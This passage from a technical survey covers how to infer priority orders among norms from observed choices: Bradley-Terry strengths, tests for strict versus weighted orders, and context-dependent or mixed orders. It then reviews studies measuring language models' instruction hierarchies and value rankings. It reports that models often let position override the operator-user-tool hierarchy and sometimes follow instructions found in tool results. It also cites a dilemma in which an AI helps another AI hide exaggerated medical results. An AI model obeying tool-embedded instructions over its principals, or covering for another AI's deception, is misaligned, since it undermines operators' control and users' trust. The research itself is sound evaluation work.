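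The same calculation shows which other orders fit the choices almost as well. Suppose the best order ranks S above T, and swapping them adds only one wrong prediction. At an error rate of 10 percent, the observed choices are then just nine times as likely under the best order as under the swapped one. Reporting only the best order would hide how close the alternative is.

### Strengths instead of ranks

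Counting errors treats all reversals alike, but an agent may be more likely to err when two norms are close in importance. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model in 1952 that allows for this. In the Bradley–Terry model, each norm i has a strength sᵢ, and when only norms i and j conflict, norm i prevails with probability

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)).

Only the difference between the strengths matters. If the strengths of S, T, P and Q are spaced 2.2 apart in that order, the weaker of two adjacent norms prevails in about 10 percent of their conflicts. This falls to 1.2 percent for norms two places apart and 0.14 percent for S and Q. A strength measures how reliably a norm prevails but, unlike a weight, doesn't determine how many minutes of lateness would justify running a red light.

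The usual way to estimate the strengths is to find the values that make the observed choices most probable. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, explain when this works. However one divides the norms into two groups, some norm in each group must have prevailed at least once over a norm in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the same condition in terms of a graph, in which an arrow runs from one norm to another if the first has ever prevailed over the second. The strengths have a unique estimate, up to a constant added to all of them, exactly when a path of arrows leads from every norm to every other.

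If the data contain no conflicts between two groups of norms, they don't determine the groups' relative strength. If the groups do conflict but one always prevails, widening the gap between them always improves the fit, so there is no finite estimate. The method therefore fails for an agent that follows a strict order without errors, because its highest norm never loses. A single error can make the estimates finite. If S has prevailed over T, T over P, and P over Q, one choice of Q over S completes a loop that connects all four norms.

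Analysts can get an estimate by limiting the norms' strengths, but the limit then determines how strong an undefeated norm appears.

Even when estimates exist, they can be imprecise for norms that few comparisons connect. Suppose a log contains hundreds of conflicts between S and T and hundreds between P and Q, but only ten that link the two groups, all between T and P. If T prevails in nine of the ten, the estimated gap between T and P is 2.2, with a margin of error of about 2.1. If T prevailed in eight, the estimate would be 1.4, and if it prevailed in all ten, the estimate would be infinite. This uncertainty affects every comparison between the groups, including S against Q, and observing more conflicts within each group doesn't reduce it.

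Bong and Rinaldo use the graph's algebraic connectivity, which is zero when the graph falls into separate parts, to measure how well the comparisons connect it. They also account for gaps in strength between norms, because one-sided conflicts reveal little about strengths. The information in one conflict is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a given norm prevails. This product is 0.25 for evenly matched norms but only 0.09 if one prevails 90 percent of the time.

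A learner that can choose which conflicts to ask about should therefore concentrate on norms of similar strength. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to predict choices from any set of items, not only from pairs. Its method sorts the items roughly, groups those of similar strength, and compares each with a representative of its group. It then links the groups by short chains of comparisons, because errors in the estimated gaps add up along a chain. For n items and a fixed accuracy, the number of queries is proportional to n log n. A learner that must fix its queries in advance needs at least on the order of n² log n.

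### What the strengths mean when the model is wrong

An agent's choices may not fit any Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting one then finds the model closest to the agent's true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared. The fitted strengths therefore depend on the mix of conflicts in the data as well as on the agent.

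Suppose an agent favours S over T, T over P, and P over S, each with probability 90 percent. If the three conflicts are equally common, the fitted strengths are all equal, and the model predicts an even chance in each conflict. If P and S rarely conflict, the fitted order is S, T, P, and the model predicts that S prevails over P about 99 percent of the time, although the true rate is 10 percent.

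More data of the same kind doesn't correct this. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that did not follow the model, then fitted the model to 131,072 comparisons. The fitted scores were close to the best the model allows, but the predicted probabilities were wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the choices followed the model.

They identify two factors that determine how well fitting predicts which option the agent prefers. One is the margin, the true gap between two scores, because an estimate still puts two items in the right order if its error is smaller than the gap. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons in the data cover the differences that matter in the test. They examined both factors in reward models, which score the answers of language models. They trained one on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and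 tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but did better than the two safety datasets, which were poorly connected to the test questions. UltraFeedback did best, with the largest margins and fairly high connectivity, but it was also tested on its own kind of question. Four datasets are too few to separate these explanations. The simulations give clearer evidence because the researchers could change one factor at a time. Choosing comparisons to improve connectivity raised accuracy when the margins were large but made little difference when they were small.

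How to resolve uncertainty about a pair of norms therefore depends on its cause. If T and P have conflicted only twice and nothing else links them, a few more conflicts may show which ranks higher. If they have conflicted a hundred times and T has prevailed in 55, the margin is so small that even a hundred more may not be enough.

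## Testing whether one strict order fits

Even an agent that never errs may add up weighted violations instead of following a strict priority order. Its choices in conflicts between two norms can't show which it does. With the earlier weights of 10, 4, 3 and 2 for safety, traffic signals, punctuality and quiet (S, T, P and Q), the delivery robot settles every such conflict as the strict order S, T, P, Q would. It departs from that order only when waiting at a red light would make it both late and noisy.

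### Setting one norm against all the lower ones

The natural test is to take the order that the pairwise conflicts support and set each norm against all the norms below it at once. The robot gives these results:

| Conflict | Total weights | Norm that a strict order would keep | What this robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| S against T, P and Q | 10 against 9 | S | Keeps S |
| T against P and Q | 4 against 5 | T | Breaks T |
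| P against Q | 3 against 2 | P | Keeps P |

For n norms, the test takes n − 1 queries (nine for ten norms), the same number as checking the adjacent pairs, but it establishes much more. Suppose the agent adds up weights, and every norm is either kept or broken. If the higher norm prevails in every query, its weight must exceed the sum of all the weights below it. In any conflict, the highest norm that distinguishes the options then outweighs all the lower norms combined, so the agent always chooses as a strict order would.

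An agent whose weights grow like powers of two, such as the earlier 8, 4, 2 and 1, always passes the test. If each norm is either violated or not, with no degrees, no experiment could distinguish this agent from one with a strict order, and someone who only wants to predict its choices doesn't need to.

Violations that come in degrees need a further test. Suppose the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and every ten minutes of lateness counts as one violation of P, which has weight 2. The robot waits at a red light if that makes it ten minutes late, since running the light has weight 4 and the lateness only 2. If waiting would make it half an hour late, the lateness has weight 6 and the robot drives through. A tester should therefore use the largest violations likely to occur, and can confirm the strict order only up to that size.

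Even then, a robot that gives up waiting after 20 minutes might have a strict order with one more norm in it. A rule against being more than 20 minutes late could rank above traffic signals, with ordinary punctuality below them. Adding noise to the wait can distinguish this robot from one that adds up weights. A robot that adds up weights will wait 18 minutes in quiet but run the light to avoid 18 minutes of noise, because running the light weighs 4 and the noisy wait weighs 4.6. If the robot has the extra rule instead, noise makes no difference to its choice.

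It may be hard to find a situation that sets one norm against nine others. Smaller groups are easier to arrange but prove less, since a norm with weight 10 prevails over any two of three norms with weights 5, 4 and 3 but loses to all three together. If a group prevails over a higher-ranked norm, the tester should repeat the conflict, because a single error by the agent would produce the same result. Dropping norms from the group one at a time then shows which ones the group needs to prevail.

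### Why weights are harder to pin down

Weights are no harder to learn than ranks by one measure, the VC dimension. In *The VC Dimension of Constraint-Based Grammars*, Bane, Riggle and Sonderegger (2008) proved that grammars with n weighted constraints have a VC dimension of n − 1, the same as for ranked constraints. They found this somewhat surprising, because n constraints have only n! rankings but infinitely many weightings, and some weightings produce languages that no ranking can. For either model, the number of random cases needed to guarantee good predictions grows in proportion to the number of constraints.

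Recovering the agent's exact priorities is another matter. Many weightings lead to identical choices, so the number to look at is how many different rankings of all the possible combinations of broken norms the weights can produce. Maclagan, in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, counted these rankings for up to seven items. The last two columns give the fewest yes-or-no answers that could distinguish all the possibilities:

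| Norms | Strict orders | Rankings that weights can produce | Fewest answers, strict order | Fewest answers, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 336 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 61,920 | 7 | 16 |
| 6 | 720 | 89,414,640 | 10 | 27 |
| 7 | 5,040 | about 1.08 trillion | 13 | 40 |

Seven norms form 21 pairs. A learner who knows which norm the agent puts first in each pair still has 214,580,603 possible rankings of the combinations, only one of which is strict. Six queries of the kind described above will confirm the strict ranking if it is correct, but finding the right one takes far longer if it isn't.

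The low VC dimension doesn't help here because a learner can predict most choices even with the wrong ranking. Even for prediction, the simple counting bound is higher for weights (about 307 cases) than for a strict order (about 115), given seven norms, 90 percent accuracy and 95 percent confidence.

An agent that fails the test for a strict order might not use weights either. For five norms in a given order, Maclagan counts 546 rankings in which the choice between two options never depends on the violations they share. Weights can produce only 516 of these.

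### Whether people follow strict orders

In a 2007 study of preferences among personal computers, Rajeev Kohli and Kamel Jedidi found that two-thirds of their subjects used some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five followed a strict order. The rest of the two-thirds fitted looser variants. Hüyük and colleagues describe one of these as letting people ignore some differences on an attribute and turn to the next attribute before finishing with the first. A shopper might first rule out computers above a certain price, then compare memory, and then return to price.

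The looser rules probably describe many shoppers better, but they would also fit more people simply because they allow more patterns of choice. The relevant figure for someone who wants to assume a strict order is one in five.

Breiss (2020), in *Constraint cumulativity in phonotactics*, investigated whether minor violations add up when people judge words. In the first experiment, 33 students learned an invented language from 32 words that all obeyed two rules. The consonants in a word were either all nasal (*m*, *n*) or all non-nasal (*p*, *t*), and the vowels were either all front (*i*, *e*) or all back (*u*, *o*). The students also practised telling correct words from words with one mistake, but never heard a word that broke both rules until the test, when they judged whether 48 new words could belong to the language:

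| New word | Judged possible |
|---|---|
| Obeys both rules | 75% |
| Breaks the vowel rule | 58% |
| Breaks the consonant rule | 37% |
| Breaks both rules | 22% |

Breiss treats this as evidence against strict ranking, because linguists' standard ranking algorithm does not distinguish among words that break a rule. But it is inconclusive as a test of a strict priority order, which also puts the word that breaks both rules last. That word ties on the consonant rule with a word that breaks only that rule, so the vowel rule decides between them.

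The fourth experiment is more informative because its 58 students judged longer words, which could break each rule in two places. Breiss scaled the acceptance rates so that the rates for the nine kinds of word added up to 1. Words with just one vowel mistake scored 0.16 and words with just one consonant mistake scored 0.13, so if there is a strict order, the consonant rule comes first. Words with one consonant mistake should then score higher than words with two, whatever their vowels. But words with one consonant mistake and two vowel mistakes scored 0.07, lower than the 0.09 for words with two consonant mistakes and correct vowels.

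We would expect this if the students added up mistakes, but the difference is small and Breiss didn't test it separately. The scores are also averages, so a mixture of students with different strict orders could produce them.

When students rated words from 0 to 100 instead, the evidence was weaker. In the first experiment, a vowel mistake didn't significantly lower the rating of a word that already had a consonant mistake. In another, 66 students learned the language just by listening, and vowel mistakes had no significant effect on their ratings. The effect was significant when Breiss repeated the rating task with 70 new students.

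Breiss also fitted two models to the first experiment and used them to predict the fourth. The weighted model had a total squared error of 0.086, compared with 0.498 for the model whose ranking varied randomly from one judgement to the next. Neither was close on correct words, which scored 0.20, while the weighted model predicted 0.45 and the ranked one 0.86.

### Inferring ordered goals and their thresholds

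Hüyük and colleagues have a method for agents that put their goals in order but ignore small differences. Each goal i has a reward rᵢ, a threshold εᵢ below which differences don't count, and a number αᵢ for how consistently the agent applies the goal. The probability that the agent regards option x as significantly better than y on goal i is

1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ))).

Swapping x and y gives the probability that y is significantly better, and the remainder is the probability of indifference. The agent starts with the top goal and moves to the next one only when it is indifferent. For example, if x is better on safety with probability 0.6, worse with probability 0.1, and better on punctuality with probability 0.8, the agent chooses x based on one of these two goals with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.84. A computer then searches for the rewards and thresholds that make the observed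 choices most probable. The same search determines which reward comes first.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated expert in cancer treatment, whose first goal was to keep the patient's average white blood cell count at five or above and whose second was to keep the tumour small. After 1,000 comparisons of treatments, the method correctly predicted 92.4 percent of new preferences, against 89.1 percent for a method that fits a single reward. Because the researchers built this order into the expert, the result shows the method can recover an order that exists, but not that real experts have one.

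They also applied it to liver transplants in the United States, using about 2.45 million comparisons between the patient who received an organ and others who were waiting. With a single reward, each extra day of need counted as much as 1.6 extra days of benefit, however large the difference. With two ordered goals, need came first, and if two patients' need differed by more than 65 days, no benefit could make up for it. When the difference was below about 60 days, need and benefit traded off at an almost constant rate.

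This matches the way American hospitals allocate livers. The system offers each liver to patients according to how sick they are, and clinicians may then refuse it in the hope of a more beneficial match. The order the method found may therefore come from the procedure rather than from anybody's priorities.

Thresholds also change what counts as a contradiction. Suppose the robot ignores any difference in the risk of injury of up to one in a million, and can choose among these routes:

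| Route | Risk of injury | Minutes late |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 in a million | 20 |
| Canal | 2 in a million | 10 |
| Main road | 3 in a million | 0 |

The agent prefers the canal to the park and the main road to the canal, because each is faster and the difference in risk is too small to count. But it prefers the park to the main road, because there the difference in risk is two in a million, which is large enough to count. These choices form a cycle, even though the agent ranks safety above punctuality throughout. Before concluding that an agent has no priority order, an observer should check whether the contradictory choices involve only small differences on a high-ranking norm.

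### Priorities that depend on the situation

An agent's order may also be strict in every situation but differ between situations. The robot might rank quiet above punctuality on residential streets but below it on an industrial estate.

Booth and colleagues represent such conditional priorities as a tree, with the most important attribute at the root. Each of that attribute's two values has its own branch, with its own next attribute. If two options share a value, they are compared on the next attribute along that branch. The shared attribute can be a norm that both options keep or both break, or a circumstance such as the type of street.

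The number of queries follows from the shape of the tree. If the root is level 0, level k has up to 2ᵏ branching points. At each of them, the learner has to find which of the n − k attributes not yet used on that branch comes next, which takes about log₂(n − k) queries. The total is

g(n) = log₂ n + 2 log₂(n − 1) + 4 log₂(n − 2) + … + 2ⁿ⁻² log₂ 2.

For ten norms, this gives the earlier figure of about 747 queries, compared with about 22 for a single order. Most of the queries are at the bottom of the tree, where ranking the last two norms takes one query in each of 256 branches.

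Real priorities are unlikely to vary this much. If only one known circumstance matters, such as whether it is day or night, the learner has to find two orders of ten norms, which takes at least 44 queries. If it already knows the daytime order and expects the same one at night, nine queries are enough to check. If each of those nine queries sets one norm against all the lower ones together, they also test whether lower norms can jointly outweigh a higher one at night.

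Booth and colleagues extend the greedy algorithm to fit a tree to past choices. At each branching point, it picks an attribute that contradicts none of the undecided choices, then divides the remaining choices by the value both options share. Two choices that no single order could explain together may fall on different branches, where they no longer conflict.

This flexibility also makes it easy to mistake an error for a special case. If the robot once takes the noisy lane by mistake, and that choice is the only one on its branch, the tree will fit it perfectly. An observer should therefore accept a branch only if it predicts choices that weren't used to build it.

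The most direct way to test whether context matters is to repeat a conflict in different surroundings. If the robot takes the noisy lane in 18 of 20 trials on the industrial estate but only 4 of 20 in residential streets, a constant error rate can't explain the difference. The observer must still check that the options tie on the higher norms in both places, because residential streets may also have more pedestrians.

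An observer who has only a log of choices can run the greedy algorithm on the choices from each type of street separately, then on all the choices together. If the algorithm finds an order for each type but none for the whole log, either the order depends on the type of street or some of the choices are errors.

Testing every combination of circumstances soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, and at nine queries per combination, testing them all would take 9,216 queries. Testing one ordinary situation and the ten that differ from it in a single circumstance takes 99, but this misses any change in the order that occurs only when two circumstances are combined, such as at night near a hospital.

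Some priorities depend on what the agent does in other cases. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) give the example of someone who wants an automated rule not to harm protected groups disproportionately. Whether the rule should spare someone then depends on whom it spares in other cases. Flanigan and Si show that comparisons within single cases can't reveal the most extreme priorities of this kind, even if the learner knows they might exist. Similarly, if the robot tries to spread its noise evenly over the town, tonight's choice of street depends on last night's. An observer could detect this by comparing whole weeks of deliveries instead of single trips.

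### Agents that switch between orders

Sometimes an agent changes its order without any visible change in the situation, for example when two operators take turns setting a robot's priorities. If T prevails over Q in 70 percent of their conflicts, the robot may have one order and make many errors, or it may switch between orders and make none. The usual error model, which gives each norm a single strength, does not distinguish these two cases.

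Whether an agent switches matters when three norms conflict at once. Suppose each of three options keeps one of T, P and Q and breaks the other two, so that the robot chooses the option that keeps its highest norm. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, a study of how language models handle conflicting instructions, describe two worlds, which look like this with the robot's norms:

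| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with order T, P, Q | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Share of time with order P, T, Q | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Share of time with order Q, P, T | 3/10 | 0 |
| Share of time with order Q, T, P | 0 | 3/10 |
| T prevails over P | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| T prevails over Q | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| P prevails over Q | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| **T, P or Q prevails when all three conflict** | **1/2, 1/5, 3/10** | **1/5, 1/2, 3/10** |

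The two worlds have identical pairwise rates, but among the three, T prevails most often in World 1 and P in World 2. An observer who has seen only pairs, however many, must make the same forecast for both worlds. The safest forecast is 0.35 for T, 0.35 for P and 0.30 for Q. In either world, it gives the actual outcomes about 6 percent less probability, on geometric average, than the true rates do. A Bradley–Terry model does worse, giving Q only 3/17, or about 18 percent, although Q prevails 30 percent of the time in both worlds.

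Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. In their model, the values an agent attaches to the options vary between occasions according to a normal distribution and may be correlated. For three or more options, infinitely many settings of the averages and correlations give the same pairwise rates. For example, if all the averages are equal, each option in a pair is chosen half the time, whatever the correlations are.

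They also prove that choices among three options determine the averages and correlations uniquely, apart from changes that affect no choice. An observer can work out how often the agent has each order of three norms, because

P(T above P above Q) = P(P above Q) − P(P prevails among the three).

If P ranks above Q, either P is at the top or the order is T, P, Q. The probability of the order T, P, Q is therefore the probability that P ranks above Q minus the probability that P is at the top. This gives 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 in World 1 and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in World 2, as in the table. For longer lists, the number of groups of three that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' method uses grows roughly with the square of the number of options, instead of with the cube as it would if the method used every group.

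With four norms, three-way choices determine the mixture only with an assumption such as the normal distribution. Suppose one robot has the order S, T, P, Q half the time and T, S, Q, P the other half, while another has S, T, Q, P half the time and T, S, P, Q the other half. Both put S above T half the time and P above Q half the time, and their choices have the same probabilities in every conflict among three norms. They differ only in how they rank P and Q when S is above T, and when T is above S. An observer can tell them apart by having each robot settle S against T and P against Q on the same occasion, before its order can change. A log should therefore record which choices the agent made on the same occasion.

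Pairwise data are more informative if the observer knows that there are only two orders. Suppose the robot follows one order on 70 percent of occasions and the other on 30 percent, without errors. Each norm then prevails over another in 0, 30, 70 or 100 percent of their conflicts, and the observer can work out both orders from these rates. If the robot follows each order half the time, the rate is 50 percent for every pair of norms that the two orders rank differently, and the observer can't tell which rankings belong to the same order.

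Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove a similar result for agents that make errors. If the data mix the choices of two Bradley–Terry agents, the pairwise rates for five or more items almost always determine each agent's item strengths and share of the data. Five items give ten pairwise rates for nine unknowns: four relative strengths for each agent and one share. Four items give only six rates for seven unknowns. The exceptions with five or more items have probability zero if the strengths and shares come from a continuous distribution.

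Mixed answers can also come from an agent that has no settled order. Flanigan and Si describe someone who must choose between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers. If a questionnaire forces an answer, the person may pick one arbitrarily, and the observer may take that choice for an error or a change of order. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they couldn't decide considerably reduced the number of queries needed to learn their preferences accurately.

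## Measuring priority orders in language models

Language models are unusually good subjects for testing these methods. A researcher can write any conflict between norms, put it to the same model thousands of times, and change one feature at a time. Each conversation can start afresh, so the model doesn't get tired or remember its last answer, as people do when they answer a question repeatedly. The researcher can also test conflicts between safety and another norm without endangering anyone.

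### Conflicting instructions

AI assistants often receive conflicting instructions from several sources. Each source has a norm, such as "do what the user asks", and developers generally want these norms to have a fixed priority order. Instructions in the system message, which comes from the operator (the business that runs the assistant), should outrank the user's. The user's instructions should outrank anything in a tool result, such as a file the assistant has opened.

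Models often break this order, but a simple test can't show why, because the source of an instruction usually determines three things at once: its position in the conversation, the technical role of its message, and the label that describes it. In October 2026, Laddha and colleagues, who also devised the two-worlds example, separated the three by keeping each instruction's wording fixed and varying only how it reached the model.

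The study used 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that no reply could satisfy together. For example, each instruction might require a different way of writing the names in a data file. The instructions came from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a note saved from an earlier session. Those from the operator and the configuration file both appeared in the system message. A program, rather than another model, checked which instruction each reply followed.

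The researchers tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. The Qwen models ran both with and without written reasoning before the answer, which brought the total to 26 settings. Together, these settings produced 1,887,356 scored replies.

These conflicts are clean by the standards of the earlier sections. In the main experiment, the two sources in each of the ten pairs conflicted in 108 scenarios, with the other three sources absent. Each source was paired with each option equally often, so an attractive option couldn't favour one source. The main weakness is that the system message always came first, but a separate experiment varied its position.

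The table gives the range within each family, counting only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions:

| | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two instructions wins, same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two instructions wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| System message, sent first, wins against a later message | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

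The first two rows come from conflicts between the user and the saved note. In reasoning mode, Qwen3.5-9B followed the first instruction 86 percent of the time when both were in one message, but only 25 percent of the time when they were in separate messages. An observer who always put the user's instruction first would probably conclude that the user outranks the note if both were in one message, and that the note outranks the user if they were in separate messages.

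The position of the system message also affected how often the models followed the operator. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it followed the system message in 22 percent of conflicts if that message came before the opposing instruction and in 69 percent if it came after. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 75 and 88 percent, so it followed the operator in most conflicts in both positions.

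In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, an operator's instruction that came first won less often when it was in the real system message than when the same labelled text was in a user message. The gap appeared in all 26 settings and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. This may be because the models' chat formats put tool descriptions beside the system message, so changing the role also changed the text around the instruction. The drop didn't occur in formatting tasks, which offered no such tools.

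### What it means for a model to rank its sources

A claim that Qwen3-4B ranks the operator below the user is incomplete without specifying where each instruction appeared. The model's choices are too mixed to fit a strict order that adds "follow the latest message" as a norm above those about sources, since the model still followed the earlier system message 22 percent of the time. In such an order, the latest message would settle every conflict between sources that used separate messages, so those conflicts would not show how the model ranks the sources.

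Models can also favor one instruction over another for reasons other than priority. They followed the user's instruction more often than the tool result's in all 26 settings, and the difference was statistically clear in 20. But when the researchers gave each instruction alone, models also followed the user's more often than the same words in a tool result, by up to 25 percentage points. Part of the user's advantage therefore didn't depend on the conflict.

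The results also depend on how undecided replies are counted. The gpt-oss models often took no action, for example because they asked for missing information. In the main experiment, gpt-oss-120b followed the system message in 76 percent of the replies that chose a side, but in 51 percent of all usable replies. For gpt-oss-20b, the shares were 63 and 35 percent.

Pairwise rates can't determine the outcomes of larger conflicts, so Laddha and colleagues measured how well the rates predict those outcomes. They fitted several models to the pairwise results, then predicted 960 trials with three sources and 960 with all five. On their scale, a score of 0 percent is as good as guessing evenly among the sources, and 100 percent is as good as knowing how often each source won for that set of sources in that order.

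| What the forecast used | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the instructions | 50–62% | 5–50% | 1–27% |
| Order, and whether each came before or after the task | 60–76% | 19–62% | 6–32% |

Knowing where the task stood improved the forecast in every setting. Adding a strength for each source to a forecast based on the order of the instructions improved it in 10 of the 14 Qwen 3.5 settings and for both gpt-oss models, but in only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 settings.

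A ranking of sources that ignored position did worse than position alone in nine of the ten Qwen 3 settings, but better for both gpt-oss models. The comparison favors the ranking, because the operator always came first and so its strength included some of the effect of position. The evidence that sources matter apart from position is therefore much better for gpt-oss than for Qwen 3.

The researchers also split the sources into two groups, with each group giving a different instruction. The larger group's instruction prevailed 66 to 75 percent of the time, compared with the 68 or 69 percent predicted by adding up its members' individual chances of prevailing. Agreement among sources therefore added little beyond those individual chances.

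Another experiment gave the models a priority order to follow. Each instruction carried a number from 1 to 6, and the system message said that lower numbers take priority. The smallest models did little better than chance. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning obeyed the rule in 98.5 percent of the replies that chose a side, but in only 87 percent of all usable replies. No setting kept even two priority levels in order in at least 95 percent of usable replies. A model may therefore violate a priority order it has just been given, so it is risky to infer its behaviour from a written hierarchy.

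All these results concern short instructions, most of them a single line, and models that people can run themselves. When the researchers put instructions inside realistic documents, the operator's share fell by 15 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 30 for gpt-oss-20b.

### From win rates to a ranking of values

Other studies measure priorities among values, such as privacy or care, instead of among sources of instructions. The researcher then has to decide which values each option favours, which is much harder than checking who gave an instruction.

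Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, used 5,728 real dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the results into four broad values. They then asked three models to choose. If Rᵢⱼ is the share of dilemmas between values i and j in which a model chose i's option, the overall score of value i is the average over its three rivals:

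Rᵢ = (Rᵢⱼ + Rᵢₖ + Rᵢₗ)/3.

If an agent had a strict order and the conflicts were perfectly clean, the four values would score 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Scores all close to 1/2 would suggest weak or changing priorities, even though the values could still be ranked by score.

The average can also put two values in the wrong order. Suppose growth wins 90 percent of its conflicts with security and with achievement but only 45 percent of those with connection, for an average of 75 percent. If connection wins 60 percent of its conflicts with security and with achievement, it averages 58 percent. The average then ranks growth first, even though connection wins 55 percent of the conflicts between the two.

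All three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection across the forums. About 92.5 percent of choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so position mattered far less here than in the instruction experiments. But each option was linked to only one value. In one dilemma, moving to a city stood for fulfilment and staying in a small town for stability. Moving might also mean leaving friends behind, and the analysis would not separate that reason from the others.

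*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks 16 values using 3,000 invented dilemmas and more than 20 models. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a stronger opponent earns more points. Each dilemma counts as a match, and the values behind the chosen action win. Like the Bradley–Terry model, Elo gives every value one number, so it ranks two values even if no dilemma has set them against each other.

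The dilemmas don't hold other values constant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which uses the full collection of 10,399 dilemmas, notes that one action can carry several values. In an example from Chiu and colleagues, an AI can report that another AI has exaggerated the results of a medicine, which favours truthfulness, or help hide the exaggeration, which favours collaboration and the protection of sick children. If a model chooses to help hide it, either collaboration or protection alone could explain the choice, so the evidence doesn't justify a rating that counts the choice as a win for both. A value can also rise in the ranking because it often supports the same action as a stronger value, which obscures the weaker value's own effect.

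The leading models all ranked privacy first or second and put creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. They differed on care. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 placed it in their top three, while GPT-4.1 placed it tenth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eleventh. The rankings changed little with more reasoning or, in most model families, with model size. But they did depend on who was affected. On average, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when it concerned humans than when it concerned other AIs, and communication ranked 6.3 places lower.

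### Abstract questions and concrete dilemmas

Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. Their 1,200 questions covered every pair in both orders, with five wordings. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked directly but first in the dilemmas. The rank correlation between the direct and dilemma rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude.

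The models' priorities in practice may really differ from those they state. But some of the gap may come from the measurement, because the direct questions compare two words without context, while the dilemmas also involve other values.

Forcing models to answer also contributes to the mismatch between their stated priorities and their choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". Models gave these neutral answers to the direct questions between 48 and 100 percent of the time. When the researchers left these answers out but still forced a choice in the dilemmas, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to 0.7, so its firm statements matched its choices fairly well.

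When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. The few remaining choices are a poor basis for a ranking. Suppose a model answers "depends" whenever it must compare a value with one of similar priority, but chooses that value over three minor ones. The value's win rate is 100 percent, even though the model has never chosen it over a value of similar priority.

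*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao et al., 2026) compared a standard questionnaire about ten basic human values with concrete dilemmas, using ten models and 1,440 questions. The questionnaire asks about one value at a time, so it contains no conflicts. Relative to the other values, tradition scored 0.78 points higher in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire on a six-point scale, and benevolence scored 0.64 points higher. Both rose in all ten models. Conformity fell by 0.99 points and power by 0.38, each in nine of the ten models.

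The profile from the dilemmas can't be a complete priority order, because they cover only 12 of the 45 pairs of values. They set power and achievement against universalism and benevolence, and they cover most pairings of self-direction, stimulation and hedonism with security, conformity and tradition. No dilemma sets any of the first four values against any of the other six, so no number of answers could show whether universalism outranks security. Counting acyclic orientations gives 14 distinguishable classes of orders for the first group and 152 for the second, so even unlimited answers from an agent that never errs could separate the 3,628,800 possible orders into only 14 × 152 = 2,128 classes.

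The researchers also asked models to argue as someone who supported or opposed a value. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the answers favoured the value most when the role supported it, less when the question was neutral, and least when the role opposed it. This shows that a model can argue for either side on request, which is weaker evidence than a change in what it would choose for itself.

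*Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) found a similar instability in models' views on responsible AI. Eight models each chose the five most important of 12 values in 50 runs, and safety was among the five in 98 percent of runs. But when the models rated seven values for specific uses such as banking and music streaming, safety came second to last. Their priorities among software requirements didn't consistently match either these ratings or their answers to direct trade-offs.

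Those trade-offs covered five pairs, each in both directions. Three pairs set performance, privacy and fairness against one another, and two set safety against autonomy and against transparency. Again, no trade-off connected the two groups, so these questions couldn't show whether a model ranks safety above privacy.

### Testing a published specification

A developer's written principles may not determine an order either. To look for such gaps, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025). Models turned each pair into a request that no answer could fully satisfy, such as asking for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters without any moral lesson. The models also wrote versions in which the user leaned towards one of the two values.

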